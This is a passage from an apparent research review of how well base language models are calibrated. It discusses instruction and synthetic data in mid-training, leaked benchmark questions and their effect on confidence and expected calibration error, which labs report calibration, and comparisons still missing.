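Olmo 3's developers say they deliberately included the reasoning and instruction data to prepare the model for post-training. The instruction data include 1.1 billion tokens from the set made for the supervised fine-tuning of Tülu 3, so Olmo 3's base model was trained on some of the data that Tülu 3 used in its first step after the base model.

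Qwen3 uses more synthetic data. Its developers used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of its 36 trillion training tokens, in formats that include textbooks, question-answering and instructions. They also raised the share of synthetic data in a second training stage of about 5 trillion tokens.

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes question-answer and instruction data as usual ingredients of mid-training, and reports that as little as 1% of instruction data can greatly reduce the instruction tuning a model needs afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data, the researchers added instruction-like data so that their models would be familiar with the kind of task in the tests.

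These data could improve or worsen calibration. They make the training text more like exam questions, and the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts better calibration when the two are alike. But if another model wrote the answers, a base model learns to predict that model's answers, including its mistakes. If the other model always gives the same answer to a given question and is right on 80% of questions, a base model that predicted its answers perfectly would have 100% confidence and an ECE of 0.20.

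So far there is little sign that mid-training harms calibration on answer letters. The two Qwen3 base models had the lowest errors of the six models in the 2026 study, although its 285-question test was too small to rank them. A direct test would compare a model just before and just after mid-training. Until someone runs that test, a good result for a recent base model is weaker evidence that plain text prediction produces good calibration than a similar result for Pythia, which was trained only on the Pile.

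### Leaked test questions

Test questions and their answers circulate on the web, so they can end up in pretraining data. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) estimates that for 8 of 13 benchmarks, more than half the questions overlap with the training data of the first Llama models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for MMLU questions online, reworded them, and probed models for stored text. It concludes that a substantial part of MMLU performance comes from recognising memorised content.

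Overlap between a benchmark and the training data doesn't always affect a model's score. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counts an example as contaminated if enough of its tokens belong to eight-token sequences that also occur in the training data. By that measure, 52% of the benchmark Natural Questions was contaminated, with virtually no effect on Llama 3's score. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri suggest a possible reason in *LogProber* (2024). They fine-tuned a small Llama model on a few reasoning puzzles. Its accuracy rose if the training covered the answers, but not if it covered only the wording of the questions.

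A model's confidence rises if test answers leak into its training data along with the questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models pretrained with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. A single copy was enough for almost all of them to assign the test's text a higher probability (a lower loss) than unlimited training on clean data was estimated to produce.

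In *PaCoST*, Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024) tested whether models are more confident on questions they were trained on. They fine-tuned two chat models on the answers to 1,000 biology questions that were newer than the models, then compared P(True) on the original questions and on reworded versions. The models were significantly more confident on the originals. On 400 questions outside the training set, the wording made no significant difference. When they applied the same test to popular open models, almost all seemed to have been trained on some of the benchmarks.

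However, high confidence doesn't prove a leak. Yax and colleagues give the example of a question about how the sequence 178178178 continues. Many models assign the answer a probability close to 1, though that exact question was probably not in their training data.

A leak probably makes a base model look better calibrated, though these experiments don't measure its effect on ECE. A model that has memorised a question gives the right answer almost all its probability, so confidence and accuracy both approach 100%. Such answers can also hide calibration errors on other questions. Suppose one bin holds 60 fresh questions, on which the model is 95% confident and right 85% of the time, and 40 leaked ones, on which it is 97% confident and always right. Average confidence in the bin is 95.8% and accuracy is 91%, so the gap is about 5 points, compared with 10 for the fresh questions alone.

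Training on leaked test questions may not make a model better at other questions of the same kind. *Hubble* (2025) compares pairs of models trained with and without deliberately inserted test questions. A single copy of a question raised accuracy on three benchmarks, but accuracy on held-out questions from the same benchmarks improved little or not at all. When the researchers inserted questions in multiple-choice form and tested them in fill-in form, more copies lowered accuracy. A low ECE that comes from memorization would therefore be a poor guide to calibration on new questions.

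Leaks matter less when comparing a base model with its chat version, because both had the same pretraining. They also can't fully explain overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eleven models on 751 questions about life expectancy, based on public US tables. About half of the 8,261 responses contained no sign that the model had learned the tables, and the models were still overconfident in those responses.

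### What laboratories publish

Of the developers in the table, only Anthropic (in 2022) and OpenAI (in 2023) measured the calibration of their own base models. Nakkiran and colleagues work at Apple, but they tested models from other companies.

The Qwen3 report, for example, gives base-model results on 15 benchmarks for general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and languages other than English, but none of them measures calibration. Outsiders measured the calibration errors in the table for Qwen3 base models, which they could do because Alibaba released the weights. They can't do the same for GPT-4, so OpenAI's unexplained diagram is still the main evidence on how well calibrated GPT-4's base model is.

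Reporting calibration would often take little extra work. A developer that scores a multiple-choice exam by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters already has the data needed to compute expected calibration error (ECE).

### Comparisons still missing

The largest open base model in the table has 141 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 Base has 671 billion, and the Qwen team has already measured its accuracy on MMLU and fourteen other benchmarks. Testing the calibration of a model that size on whole test sets, with confidence intervals, would show whether GPT-4's result is typical of large models. The intervals should come from resampling whole questions, because the four options of one question are not independent.

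Studies also need to match prompts more closely between base and chat models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested chat models with and without the chat template, but base models only without it. Testing base models with the template would show whether it harms calibration by itself or only after post-training. Giving both versions of a model the same solved examples would be equally useful, since examples help base models much more than chat models.

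There is little evidence on calibration in languages other than English. *Mind the Gap* tested only one Llama base model on MMLU in other languages. The Qwen team tested its base models on a multilingual version of MMLU but reported only accuracy (86.7% for the largest model), not calibration.

No study in the table measures calibration within long answers. A reply of several paragraphs contains many claims, and a user would want to know how likely each is to be true. Nakkiran and colleagues sample short answers and group them by meaning, but this method won't work well for long replies, because two long replies rarely agree on everything. Researchers would have to split the replies into separate claims and estimate a confidence for each.

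The effects of newer training data can also be tested. Researchers could compare Hubble's paired models to measure how much training on a leaked test changes the ECE, and compare Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after mid-training to measure the effect of instruction data.
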